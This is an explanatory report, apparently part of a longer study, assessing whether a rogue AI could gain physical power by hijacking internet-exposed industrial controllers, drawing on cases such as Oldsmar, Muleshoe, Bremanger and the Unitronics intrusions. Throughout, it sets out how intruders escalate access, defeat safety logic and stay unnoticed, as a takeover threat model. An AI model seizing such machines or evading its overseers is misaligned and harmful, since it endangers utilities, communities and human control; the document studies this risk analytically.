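# Hijacked industrial controllers and connected machines as a source of physical power for a rogue AI

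## How machines are controlled over the internet, and what taking one over means

Small computers run pumps, boilers, conveyor belts and electrical switchgear all over the world, and many have an internet connection that staff use to monitor and adjust the equipment remotely. Intruders sometimes use it too. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs outside the control of its developers and of any lawful operator, would have no body or machinery of its own. To act on the physical world, it would have to pay people and companies or take over existing machines. Could taking over machines give it physical power, or would it only be able to break things for a while?

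Most of the evidence comes from human intruders. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). An internet-exposed device is one that anyone on the public internet can reach directly.

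### A pump and a tank

Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical processes operational technology, or OT, to distinguish them from office IT. The basic unit of OT is the control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as having sensors that take measurements, a controller that turns those measurements into commands based on target values, and actuators that carry out the commands. The process then changes, the sensors take new measurements, and the loop repeats.

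The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that runs a stored program to read sensors and drive actuators. Actuators are devices that turn a signal into physical action, such as pumps, valves, breakers and motors.

In a common arrangement, a pump moves water from a well to a tank on a hill above a small town. Researchers build miniature versions of this system to practise on, and *ICS-SimLab* (Brown, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes one with a real tank, sensors, actuators and a PLC. In the made-up example used here, the tank is 10 metres deep with a floor of 50 square metres. The pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 40.

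1. A level sensor measures the depth of the water, say 6.9 metres, and sends the figure to the controller.
2. The controller compares it with the setpoint, the value it tries to hold, which is 8 metres. The control logic (the program that determines what the actuators do) has a simple rule: start the pump when the level is a metre or more below the setpoint, and stop it when the level gets there.
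3. The controller sends a start signal to the pump, which is the actuator.
4. The tank gains 60 cubic metres an hour, so the water rises 1.2 metres an hour. After 55 minutes the sensor reads 8 metres and the controller stops the pump. The town goes on drawing water, the level sinks, and the loop starts over.

Staff monitor the tank's level on an operator screen, often called an HMI (human-machine interface), where they can also type in a new setpoint. A utility with many tanks will usually add SCADA, software that supervises controllers across scattered sites.

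Sensors fail and people mistype, so tanks have further protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 604.1320 Level Controls* requires storage tanks to have level controls, level indicators, and warnings for both overflow and low water. In the example, the controller raises a high-level alarm and stops the pump at 9 metres. This is safety logic, the part of the control logic that raises alarms and shuts equipment down when the process passes its limits. At 9.3 metres, the rising water lifts a float switch, which opens the pump's electrical circuit and stops the pump without any software. If that also fails, an overflow pipe at 9.5 metres lets the water run out onto the hillside.

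The size of the tank determines how quickly a fault causes trouble. If the pump is stuck on and the float switch is broken, the water takes 75 minutes to rise from 8 metres to the overflow pipe. If the pump is stuck off, the town takes ten hours to empty the tank from the same level. Either way, someone has time to notice, drive up the hill and work the pump by hand. This is called manual fallback, which means that staff run equipment themselves when its automatic control fails or they cannot trust it. Other processes allow much less time, and staff may have only seconds to respond to a fault in a spinning turbine.

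### Four kinds of access

People use the word "hacked" for any of four quite different things an intruder might gain by getting into this system.

The least an intruder can gain is a view of the process. The intruder can read the water level and watch the pump go on and off, but this has no physical effect. It can still help the intruder prepare. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes intruders copying project files, which hold a controller's program and configuration, to their own servers before altering them.

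The ability to change settings is the first level of access that lets an intruder move water. An intruder with access to the operator screen can lower the setpoint from 8 metres to 3, and the controller will let the tank run down. If the intruder raises the setpoint to 9.8 metres instead, the alarm still goes off at 9 metres and the safety logic stops the pump. An intruder at this level can do only what the screen was designed to allow, and the owner can undo the change by typing the old number back in.

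Rewriting the control logic gives an intruder more control than changing a setpoint. The intruder can replace the rule about the setpoint, so that the pump runs on any schedule the intruder likes while the screen still shows a setpoint of 8. Retyping the number no longer helps, and the owner has to find the altered program and load a clean copy. Some controllers guard against this with a physical key switch, which can't be turned over the internet. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) recommends leaving the switch in the "Run" position except during programming. A new program also works only through the wires already in place, so the tank's controller can start and stop a pump but can't be reprogrammed to operate a lathe.

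The fourth is the ability to defeat safety logic. The intruder deletes the alarm at 9 metres and the shutdown that goes with it, so the water keeps rising with no warning until the float switch, which has no software, cuts the power at 9.3 metres. How much harm an intruder can do at this level depends heavily on whether the site has this kind of software-free protection. Intruders have defeated safety logic at real sites, including one US victim where the FBI found a program that kept the ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held the equipment within safe limits.

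Not every intruder gains these four one at a time, in order. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) points out that several common industrial protocols have no authentication. A person who can reach the controller directly may therefore be able to read and command it from the start, while a person who has only the operator screen may never be able to do more than change settings.

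Intruders can also deprive the owner of accurate information or access without necessarily gaining control themselves. They can send false readings to the operator screen, so that staff see a level of 8 metres while the tank runs dry. Or they can lock the owner out by changing a device's password or network address. A lock-out may sometimes give the intruder control of the machine, but if the new address drops the controller off the network, the intruder has probably lost access too.

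The harm from a lock-out varies widely. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint notice from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists four factors, all with little to do with the intruder's skill, that affected how much harm was done at the utilities that reported attacks: whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, which model it was, what function it supported, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

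### Why these devices are on the internet at all

Leaving a controller open to anyone in the world is often a mistake, but it was usually put online for a sensible reason. The equipment may be somewhere nobody works, such as a tank on a hill, and a modem costs far less than sending a van out every day. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), from a company that scans the whole internet, places many exposed devices in pump houses, substations and remote well sites, where a cellular link may be the only connection available. Rodda and Mavroudis cite an industry survey in which 54% of businesses had remote access to their OT in 2024, up from 40% two years earlier.

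Owners may not know that their equipment has a cellular modem. CISA (2026) warned water utilities that contractors, equipment vendors and their own staff had installed modems that appear in no inventory and that routine security checks miss. CISA thinks even well-run utilities should go and look for them, but smaller utilities may not have anyone to do it. The United States has between 150,000 and 170,000 water systems, and *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026), by the security company Tenable, notes that small utilities typically have tight budgets and no dedicated OT security staff.

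Industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 or 30 years, and owners are reluctant to update equipment that works, because an update means downtime and might break the process. Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 controllers of a single model still running software with a serious flaw that had been public since January 2018, more than seven years earlier.

Warning the owners of exposed machines is hard. About 70% of the exposed machines that Censys observes are on consumer and mobile networks, where the public registration record often names the phone company instead of the utility. Even when researchers reach the right people, they may not get a response. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, wrote to four industrial plants in Germany about exposed controllers. After 90 days none had replied, and all the devices were still online.

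### How many there are

Censys counts about 134,000 exposed hosts (machines with their own internet addresses) worldwide in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 2024. More than 40,000 of them are in the United States. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports around 180,000 addresses a month during 2025, based on scans by the security company Bitsight. Mladenov and colleagues found about 150,000 in January 2025, while Rodda and Mavroudis found only 68,243.

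The counts are not directly comparable because the scans covered different sets of industrial protocols, used different search engines, and ran over different periods. Mladenov and colleagues counted only machines that completed an exchange in an industrial protocol. Counting every machine with the relevant port open would have given about 23 times as many, nearly all of them irrelevant.

Some of the remaining hosts are decoys that security researchers set up to imitate industrial controllers, so they can attract attackers and record their methods. Mladenov and colleagues judged that decoys made up 15% of their hosts in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025, though they had low confidence in about a third of the 2024 identifications. For some protocols the share reached 92%.

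Duplicates inflate the totals further. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, found published US counts of equipment made by Rockwell Automation that ranged from 1,610 to 3,891. In a sample of 434 hosts, many had neighbouring addresses and identical software, which suggests several devices at a single site. Grouping them left 285 apparent installations. In a larger set, about a third of the hosts were cellular modems that connected a controller to the internet.

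Removing 15 to 25% of Censys's 134,000 as decoys and dividing the rest by Cheek's 1.52 gives roughly 66,000 to 75,000 sites. This estimate deserves little weight, because Cheek's sample was not random and covered one maker's equipment in one country, and Censys may already have filtered out some decoys. Still, it suggests that the real number of sites is in the tens of thousands.

Scans also miss devices. Cheek found 1,512 Rockwell controllers at a single moment but 2,810 over a month, because many of them connect only intermittently. Controllers on a phone company's private network do not appear, and some very old models use a protocol that the usual counts leave out. Umbelino stresses instead that devices often change address, so a long count includes some of them twice. Cheek tested for this and found that only 28 of 2,623 devices had changed address. Both may well be right about their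 own data, since Umbelino's covers the whole world and many kinds of equipment.

The larger difficulty in assessing physical power is that a scan shows the make of a controller but seldom what it is attached to. The controller might run a town's only well or an ornamental fountain. Of some 40,000 exposed US devices in Censys' *Research Report* (2024), more than half used protocols for building control, such as heating and lighting, and about 18,000 were more likely to be industrial. Umbelino's total includes fuel-tank gauges and backup batteries. Much of this equipment could cause real nuisance if hijacked, but very little of it is used to make anything.

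A count of exposed devices also doesn't show which ones have been attacked. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) lists 4,148 exposed Rockwell hosts on the day of CISA's warning to water utilities but doesn't confirm an attack on any of them. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) tracked more than 10,000 exposed devices over four years and found that their number was growing and that they were going unpatched, yet the mass attacks experts had been predicting for nearly a decade had not happened. Security was already weak then, but more people now seem to want to exploit it.

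### Disruption, control and use

Suppose an intruder does get into the tank's controller. Three outcomes are worth keeping apart.

A one-off disruption is a physical effect that ends when the owner notices and recovers. The intruder lowers the setpoint, the tank runs down, an operator sees it and types 8 back in. Lasting control is the ability to direct a machine repeatedly, over weeks or longer, against its owner's wishes. An intruder who had hidden a few lines in the control logic, and could stop the pump at will all winter, would have that. Productive use means using a machine to make, move, repair or power something the intruder wants. The tank offers almost none of this even to an intruder with complete and permanent control of it, because the only thing it can do is supply water to a town. (An AI whose data centre took its cooling water from that tank might feel differently.)

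Five questions sort real cases into these categories:

1. What physically changed? Water may have spilled or pressure dropped, or the only change may have been a message on a screen.
2. For how long?
3. What ended it? Staff may have taken over by hand, or a device like the float switch may have tripped. Sometimes the intruder simply leaves.
4. What did the intruder still hold afterwards? This could be a working password, an altered program that nobody has found, or a copy of the plant's files.
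5. Did the intruder gain productive use of anything?

Public accounts tend to cover the first question well but the rest unevenly. For example, CISA's July 2026 alert reports "sustained manual operations" at water utilities but does not give the number of days they lasted.

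## Settings changed through an operator's screen: Oldsmar, Muleshoe and Bremanger

The best-known case of a setting changed through an operator's screen comes from Oldsmar, a city of nearly 15,000 people near Tampa, Florida. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had raised the lye setting at the city's drinking water plant to a dangerous level. Oldsmar came up often in congressional hearings on cybersecurity for the next two years. Then the man who had been city manager at the time of the incident said there had been no attack. Two less famous cases, an overflowing water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, and an open floodgate in Bremanger, Norway, are better evidence because both actually released water.

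### The sheriff's account of Oldsmar

The Oldsmar plant treats brackish groundwater and adds a little lye (sodium hydroxide) to control acidity and remove metals. At about 8:00 a.m. on Friday 5 February 2021, someone connected remotely to the plant's computer. According to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021), this caused no concern because supervisors regularly monitored the system that way. At 1:30 p.m. an operator saw someone connect again, open the lye controls and raise the setting. The connection lasted three to five minutes, and the operator put the setting back immediately.

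Sheriff Bob Gualtieri gave the numbers at a press conference the following Monday. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) quotes him as saying the setting went from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, although WUSF (2021), a local public radio station, reports 11,000. He called the increase "potentially dangerous" but said the public was never in danger. Both statements can be true, because changing a setting on a screen does not immediately change the water people drink.

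The operator was the first safeguard. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, said that if the operator had not been watching, the extra lye would have set off pH alarms in time for staff to correct the dose. Zeus News quoted Gualtieri as saying that the water would have taken more than a day to enter the supply. An intruder could therefore have got the extra lye into the supply only if, for more than a day, the operator had missed the change and the staff had ignored or lost their alarms.

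The equipment may also have limited the dose, since a controller can't deliver more of a chemical than the pump can move or the tank holds. The plant can treat 2 million gallons a day, about 7.6 million litres. At full capacity, it would use roughly 760 kilograms of lye a day at 100 parts per million, and 84 tonnes a day, or 3.5 tonnes an hour, at 11,100 parts per million. A dosing pump and storage tank sized for the lower amount would probably fall far short of the higher one. This is an inference from the plant's capacity, not a finding of the investigation, and a pump stuck at its maximum could still have done harm.

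Three days after the press conference, the FBI, CISA, the Environmental Protection Agency and a body that shares security information among state and local governments issued a joint warning about Oldsmar. They stated as fact that there had been an intrusion but were less certain how it happened. They wrote that the intruders had "likely" exploited weaknesses such as poor password security and an outdated operating system, and had possibly come in through desktop-sharing software.

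### What officials said two years later

Braithwaite gave a different account to a conference of public administrators on 20 March 2023. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* reports that he called the episode a "non-event" that was over in two minutes, and complained that law enforcement and the media had treated it as a cyberattack. He said the FBI had found "no evidence of any access from the outside" after four months, and that the likely culprit was the employee everyone had praised for catching the change, who had been "banging on his keyboard". The FBI's Tampa office declined to comment.

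The following month the FBI did comment, telling CyberScoop for *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* that it was "not able to confirm that this incident was initiated by a targeted cyber intrusion".

The FBI's statement is weaker than what Braithwaite attributed to it. The FBI failed to confirm a break-in, which doesn't establish that there wasn't one, and it did not publicly blame the employee. The word "targeted" also leaves open the possibility that someone stumbled on an open remote connection without knowing what it belonged to. Much of the coverage missed these distinctions. ABC Action News reported that both Braithwaite and the FBI now thought an employee had probably caused the incident, and WUSF's *Official says 'hack' of Oldsmar city water treatment plant in 2021* reported that the intrusion "apparently never happened". Meanwhile, the sheriff's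 office said its case was still open, the city wouldn't discuss it, and CISA referred questions to the FBI.

A third possibility, suggested early on by the Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which utilities exchange security warnings, is that an authorised person might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and forgotten to delete the old zeros. That slip would give 11,000 or 11,100, the two figures reported in the press. It would also fit with the operator seeing a remote user at work, if that user was a colleague, but less well with Braithwaite's version, in which the operator made the change himself.

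Public accounts variously blame an outside attacker, a colleague's typing mistake and the operator who raised the alarm, and the record does not settle which is right. Braithwaite was passing on the FBI's conclusions second-hand, and he had reason to resent the investigations, which he said had made his staff feel accused of a crime. The sheriff spoke only three days into his inquiry. Nobody has publicly established whether anyone outside the city connected at 1:30, or whether any extra lye went into the water before the operator corrected the setting.

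Whether there was an attacker at Oldsmar matters less than it might seem for judging what a hijacker could do. In every account, someone changed a setting, and the same person or someone else changed it back within minutes, with no significant effect on the water.

### An overflowing tank in Muleshoe

On 18 January 2024 a resident of Muleshoe, a town of about 5,000 people in northwest Texas, called the city to report an overflowing water tank. According to Insurance Journal's *Tiny Texas City Repels Russia-Tied Hackers Eyeing Water System* (2024), staff found that they had largely lost control of the water system, took it offline and called the company that supplied its software.

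The city manager, Ramon Sanchez, told Lyngaas (*Russia-linked hacking group suspected of carrying out cyberattack on Texas water facility*) that hackers had broken into a remote login system for the software that operators use to control the tank. He said the tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, until staff disconnected the hijacked machine and ran the system by hand. The city then replaced the software.

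In other accounts, the overflow lasted longer. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Fallon (2024), two members of Congress relied on press reports that tens of thousands of gallons had escaped within two hours. This is a guess, but Sanchez may have counted from the resident's call and the newspapers from the start of the spill.

The volume was small either way. If each resident uses 100 gallons a day, the town uses half a million, so a loss of 50,000 gallons would be about two and a half hours' supply. SEJ's *Texas Hack May Be First Disruption Of U.S. Water System By Russia* quotes the Washington Post as saying that the water ran into the street and the drains. Local officials said the public was in no danger, according to The Texas Tribune's *Rural Texas towns report cyberattacks that caused one water system to overflow* (2024), and Lyngaas reports no effect on drinking water.

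The Muleshoe incident closely resembles the previous section's made-up example of the tank on the hill, with the pump stuck on and nothing to stop it. In Muleshoe, though, the first warning came from a member of the public, so either no alarm went off or nobody acted on one in time.

Hackers also tried other nearby towns, with less success. In Abernathy, staff noticed an intruder within 30 seconds and cut the connection while the intruder was trying to change passwords. Lockney's staff also caught the activity early. In Hale Center, the software company that also served Muleshoe warned the city manager, Mike Cypert, who ran across his office to unplug the computer that controlled the water system. A shared supplier can spread risk between towns, but here it also helped Hale Center get a warning. Cypert's contractor later counted 37,000 attempts on the city's firewall in four days.

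On the day of the overflow, a group calling itself Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) posted a video of someone working Muleshoe's controls. Analysts at Mandiant, Google's security company, found links between CARR's online accounts and Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit best known for cutting off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. They couldn't tell whether Sandworm had attacked Muleshoe or other Russian speakers were using CARR's name.

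US officials went further in December 2025, when the Justice Department announced an indictment alleging that Russian military intelligence had founded, funded and directed CARR. On the same day, CISA and agencies from more than a dozen countries issued a more cautious advisory, *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025). They assess that Russian military intelligence "likely" supported the group's creation. So there is good reason to connect CARR with the Russian state, but less reason to conclude that a Russian officer ordered the tank overflow in Texas.

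### An open floodgate in Bremanger

On 7 April 2025 hackers took control of a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, and opened a floodgate. The gate released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before authorities detected the intrusion and stopped it, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). No one was injured.

Those figures multiply to 7.2 million litres, or 7,200 cubic metres. *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for hijacking dam* (Whittaker, 2025) correctly compares this to about three Olympic swimming pools, but its phrase "millions of gallons" slightly overstates the volume, which is 1.9 million gallons.

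Flooding depends on how fast water arrives, so giving the total in swimming pools makes the release sound more dangerous than it was. The flow was five hundred litres, or half a cubic metre, a second. A stream two metres wide and half a metre deep carries that much when it moves at half a metre a second, which is slower than walking pace. Even a small Norwegian river in flood can carry many times as much. *Norway blames Russia for cyberattack on hydropower dam* (Goncharova, 2025) reports that water levels were well below flood capacity, which is why the extra flow did no damage.

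Unless the hackers had checked the river beforehand, it was only by chance that it had room for the extra water. The same command at a bigger gate, with the river already high and people on the banks, could kill someone. What an intruder can do with a floodgate depends on the size of the gate, the water behind it and the state of the river below, and the intruder can't choose any of these after finding an exposed dam.

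Norway did not officially blame anyone until August, when Beate Gangås, the head of its police security service, attributed the incident to pro-Russian hackers. The Russian embassy denied involvement. Wikipedia's *Bremanger dam sabotage* says the authorities are not sure which group was responsible, although a three-minute video bearing a pro-Russian group's name reportedly appeared on Telegram on the day of the attack.

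The Bremanger gate stayed open for four hours and the Muleshoe tank overflowed for two at most. In both cases the effect lasted until the owner found out and responded, so the longer time at Bremanger doesn't show that the hackers there had firmer control. A water tower spilling next to a park is easy to notice, while a modest rise in a river below a dam might go unseen for much of a day. Neither intruder kept control once staff took over, and neither put the machine to productive use. The water released at Bremanger would eventually have gone down the river anyway.

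### What else the hacktivists have done

CARR belongs to a loose set of pro-Russian hacktivists, politically motivated hackers who mostly want attention. In May 2024, CISA (2024) and its partners described the hacktivists' attacks on industrial equipment as mostly a nuisance. By December 2025, CISA's joint advisory listed physical damage among the effects, though still no injuries. Victims most often reported a temporary loss of view, in which staff could no longer follow the process on their screens and had to go and manage it by hand. Even a minor intrusion could mean paying a specialist to reprogram a controller.

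*United States vs Dubranova* (2025), the indictment behind the Justice Department's announcement, describes CARR members researching victims and coordinating attacks in private Telegram chats. The defendant, Victoria Dubranova, pleaded not guilty. Breached.company's *The Ukrainian Woman Who Sabotaged Children's Water Parks* describes the alleged attacks one by one. It is useful but needs careful reading, since the "parasitic acid" it mentions is presumably peracetic acid, a disinfectant. The table adds three incidents that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) describes without naming the victims or the groups responsible.

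| Site | What the intruders changed | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas water system, August 2024 | Pump settings | About 200,000 gallons lost | Breached.company |
| Colorado oil wells, October 2024 | Rate of chemical injection | Chemical supplies ran out | Breached.company |
| California meat plant, November 2024 | Refrigeration | Over 2,000 pounds of meat spoiled, an ammonia leak and a four-hour evacuation | Breached.company |
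| Canadian water facility, 2025 | Water pressure | Worse service for the community | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| Canadian oil and gas company, 2025 | Fuel-tank gauge | False alarms | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| Canadian grain silo, 2025 | Temperature and humidity | Potentially unsafe conditions if nobody had caught them in time | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |

All this amounts to very little, according to Uren (2025) in *Dumb and Dumber*. He notes that all the drinking water CARR allegedly spilled in the United States would not fill one Olympic pool, and that the indictment puts the damage at the meat plant at "more than $5,000". CARR's other victims included a car wash in Florida.

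Uren is right about the water, but the $5,000 is probably a legal threshold rather than a measure of the loss. US computer-crime law uses that figure as a threshold for charging this kind of damage as a felony, so prosecutors have a reason to write "more than $5,000" however large the loss was. The meat plant is also the most worrying case in the table. Switching off refrigeration led to a toxic gas leak and an evacuation, and the hackers didn't need to understand how that would happen. CISA and its partners conclude that these groups often misunderstand the processes they interfere with and can't predict the results. They are less effective as a result, but still dangerous.

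The intruders did try to make money from their access. Energy Connects' *Russian Hacker Pleads Guilty in Oil and Gas Facility Attacks* (2026) covers the case of Artem Revenskii, a member of a related group called Sector16. Prosecutors said the group took control of oil pumps and storage at a site in Texas in January 2025, and later planned to sell the Russian government access to one in North Dakota. Its members also discussed a $75,000 offer to cause an explosion at a gas facility in Ukraine. Revenskii told a co-conspirator that he expected about $60,000 for blacking out all of Ukraine for three days. It isn't clear that he managed any of this.

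In the meantime, Revenskii helped pay for the group's hacking through a hotel-booking fraud. The group had gained access to oil and gas installations on two continents, and hoped to be paid for damaging them or handing over the access. A rogue AI in the same position might also find a buyer. The sale would give it money to spend on other things, but not an oil field of its own.

### How bad evidence distorts the picture

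The people who know most about these break-ins have reasons to describe them inaccurately. Hacktivists want to look powerful, and CISA and its partners found that they regularly make false or exaggerated claims and often name the wrong victim, because they get into a machine first and try to work out whose it is afterwards. A tally of their posts will overstate the number of attacks and their effects, and may count one incident twice if the real victim also reports it. Even neutral sources can describe the same target differently. The Dutch "children's water park" in Breached.company's list appears to be the same target that Uren calls a water fountain.

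Officials make a different mistake when they announce early. The sheriff in Oldsmar was warning the public about what looked like an attempted poisoning, and it is hard to blame him for not waiting four months. But his early account was reported around the world, and the FBI's later statement got far less coverage. Someone who still counts Oldsmar as a confirmed attack will overestimate how often outsiders reach chemical dosing controls. Anyone who reads the 11,100 figure as a measurement of the water, when it was only a setting, will also overestimate how much harm outsiders can do once they reach those controls.

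In September 2025 a pro-Russian group called TwoNet boasted of disrupting a Dutch water facility that the security company Forescout had built as a decoy. The Record's *Pro-Russian hackers caught bragging about attack on fake water utility* describes how the intruder put an obscene message on the login page, changed settings and disabled alarms. It is unclear whether any of the group's other claimed attacks took place.

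A decoy gives good evidence of what an intruder wants to do but poor evidence of what would have happened at a real plant. It has no operator to notice the change and no float switch to cut the power, so every command appears to succeed. It may also be easier to break into than a typical plant. Peterson (2025), a specialist in control-system security, judges in *Water Treatment Honeynet Incident Analysis* that this decoy had a factory-set password and was a very easy target. He adds that decoys may also understate attackers' skill. Standard scanning tools can recognise many decoys, so skilled intruders may spot them and leave, and researchers who rely on decoys will then mostly see the clumsy ones. Peterson doesn't know how realistic Forescout's decoy was, so he can't say whether TwoNet should have recognised it as a decoy. He thinks attackers have improved somewhat, noting that nobody ever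 tried the industrial commands on a decoy controller his own company set up in 2007.

Only two of the four water-site hijackings reported in headlines, at Oldsmar, Muleshoe, Bremanger and the Dutch plant, remain credible after checking, and the reported attempt at mass poisoning does not. The two incidents spilled about 7,400 cubic metres of water, nearly all of it at Bremanger, and injured no one.

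Public accounts can understate attacks as well as exaggerate them, because owners have reasons to play an attack down or say nothing. ASCE quotes Jacques Brados, an engineering consultant, on a US water utility, never named by the authorities, where hackers altered the chemical doses in 2016. If such incidents are common, the public cases are an undercount and may leave out the worst attacks.

For a rogue AI, the most important bias in these cases is in how long the intrusions lasted. According to CISA and its partners, the usual hacktivist gets in, records the screen while changing a few settings, disconnects and posts the video. The aim is publicity, which alerts the owner. These intrusions were short partly because the intruders had no wish to stay. An intruder who wanted to keep control of a pump for months would leave the alarms alone, change nothing that people driving past could see,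 and post no video. Cases like Muleshoe and Bremanger therefore provide little evidence of how long a quiet intruder could last, though they show how quickly owners recover from one who wants to be noticed.

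## The Unitronics controllers, 2023

In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began breaking into controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. Like the intruders at Muleshoe and Bremanger, the group wanted publicity, and it left its name on the screens. Unlike them, it also wiped control logic, loaded its own programs, and changed settings so that the owners could not connect remotely to repair the damage.

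The main source is CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a joint advisory that agencies from the United States, Canada, Britain and Israel expanded a year later. The agencies link the group to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. They say it took over at least 75 devices in the United States between November 2023 and January 2024, probably in four waves, and that at least 34 of these belonged to water and wastewater systems. The *2025 OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2025) by Dragos, an industrial security company, puts the number of victims worldwide at nearly 100 organisations. Both counts are based on investigation. The group's own claims are less reliable, since several of its earlier ones about Israeli targets were false.

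### One password for a whole product line

The break-ins took little skill. Unitronics shipped the controllers with a default password, and the victims had either never changed it or had no password at all. The same password therefore worked on every controller whose owner had kept the default.

WHYY's *Pa. water authority one of several organizations breached by Iran-affiliated hackers* reports that an online search on 2 December 2023 found more than 200 of these devices exposed in the United States and more than 1,700 worldwide. The 75 compromised devices equal more than a third of 200, and even a quarter would be a very high success rate. The true share was probably lower than a third, because the 75 were compromised over about three months while other devices went online and offline, and some owners may have unplugged theirs before the search.

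The group targeted a manufacturer for political reasons, and its victims were owners who happened to have bought from that company. Federal officials told the chairman of one hacked water authority that the other victims included four utilities and an aquarium. Factories, hospitals and energy companies also use the same controllers. After the group cut off the water to a rural district in the west of Ireland, the Irish government said nothing suggested that anyone had specifically targeted services in Ireland.

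Some owners may not have known they were at risk, because other companies resell the controllers under their own brand names. A utility could read a warning about Unitronics and not realise that it had one of the controllers.

Anyone else who knows a default password can use it too. Sophos, another security company, notes that a separate pro-Palestinian group, GhostSec, claimed in October 2023 to have attacked Unitronics devices that controlled water pumps across Israel. An intruder who logs in with the default password doesn't have exclusive control of the machine unless they change the password, and the owner or a rival may change it first. CyberAv3ngers set its own passwords on some functions, one of the ways it kept owners from reprogramming their controllers remotely.

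### A picture on the screen and an empty program

The hacked Unitronics models combine a controller and an operator screen in one unit, so a single login gave the intruders access to both. They displayed a message on the screen that read, in part, "You have been hacked, down with Israel."

Defacing a screen stops staff from seeing the process, but the pump keeps starting and stopping as before unless the attacker replaces its control logic.

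The agencies did not publicly describe the replacement programs until December 2024, a year after the first advisory, and many accounts still treat the campaign as vandalism. Securonix, for example, describes defaced screens and attackers who apparently wanted to show off their access rather than cause physical harm. That may be right about the motive, but it omits the more serious part of the attack, the replacement of the controllers' programs. According to CISA, the new programs had no inputs or outputs. A controller running one reads no sensors and sends no commands to any actuator. Such a program would leave the pump at the made-up tank on the hill stuck off.

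The group could use its programs so widely partly because they were empty. A working program has to match its site, including which wire comes from the level sensor, which one starts the pump, and how full the tank should be. An empty program needs none of this. CISA reports that the group wrote a separate file for each type of device, which is far less work than writing one for each site. To run the pumps at 75 sites, the group would have had to study each one. An AI could probably do that much faster than a small team of people, so this obstacle may not last.

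CISA doesn't say how many of the 75 devices received an empty program and how many only a picture. It warns that the same access could have allowed "more profound" physical effects. The warning is reasonable, because anyone who can load an empty program can also load a harmful one. There is no public evidence that the group tried to do so.

### Aliquippa and Erris

Public accounts describe what physically happened at only two of the sites.

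The first is Aliquippa, a town northwest of Pittsburgh. On Saturday 25 November 2023 the hackers stopped a pump at a booster station that raises the pressure on a line supplying the neighbouring townships of Raccoon and Potter. *Iranian-Linked Cyber Army Had Partial Control Of Aliquippa Water System* (Paul, 2023) quotes the water authority's chairman, Matthew Mottes: "It sent an alarm and we took control manually." Workers disabled the controller and used backup methods to maintain the pressure. The general manager, Robert Bible, said no customers lost water, according to TribLive.

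"Partial control" of the water system overstates what the hackers achieved, which was to stop one pump. The pump station was miles from the treatment plant and on a separate computer network, which it shared with a few security cameras. The pump was only a few years old, while the plant dated from the 1930s. Mottes said staff still did most of the treatment by hand, so a similar attack on the plant could not have affected water quality.

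The second site is the Binghamstown/Drum group water scheme in Erris, a thinly populated part of County Mayo on Ireland's west coast. It is a small private supply with its own committee and a caretaker. Quinn, in *Anti-Israeli hackers leave 180 Mayo homes without water in cyberattack*, reports that 180 homes had no water on a Thursday and Friday, which other accounts place at 30 November and 1 December. The Irish government put the number at about 160 households, according to The Record's *Two-day water outage in remote Irish region caused by pro-Iran hackers*. The supply came back on Friday night, so the outage probably lasted two days at most and may have lasted little more than one.

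Noel Walsh, a member of the scheme, told Quinn that the committee normally got a phone alert when the supply failed, but this time none came. The caretaker went to the pump house and found the hackers' message on the screen. It then took all of Friday to bypass the controller so that the water could flow under manual control.

The two sites had the same make of controller and saw the same message, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the hackers tried harder in Ireland. But the owners were in very different positions. CBS News' *Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa hacked by Iranian-backed cyber group* reports that Aliquippa got an alarm as soon as the hack happened. Aliquippa also had crews on hand and a way to run without the controller. The Irish scheme had to discover the fault in person and then work out a bypass. The hack may also explain why no phone alert went out, since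 an empty program would have stopped the alerts if the controller that ran the pump also sent them. Quinn doesn't say whether the controller sent them.

Walsh thought Ireland's national water company would have had far better defences. Size is not the only factor, however. WHYY's *Cybersecurity at water utilities a national concern after Pa. water authority hacked* reports that some American water authorities also lack a built-in manual backup. The intruders could not have known which kind of site they were attacking. They had no control over how long the effect would last and probably did not know.

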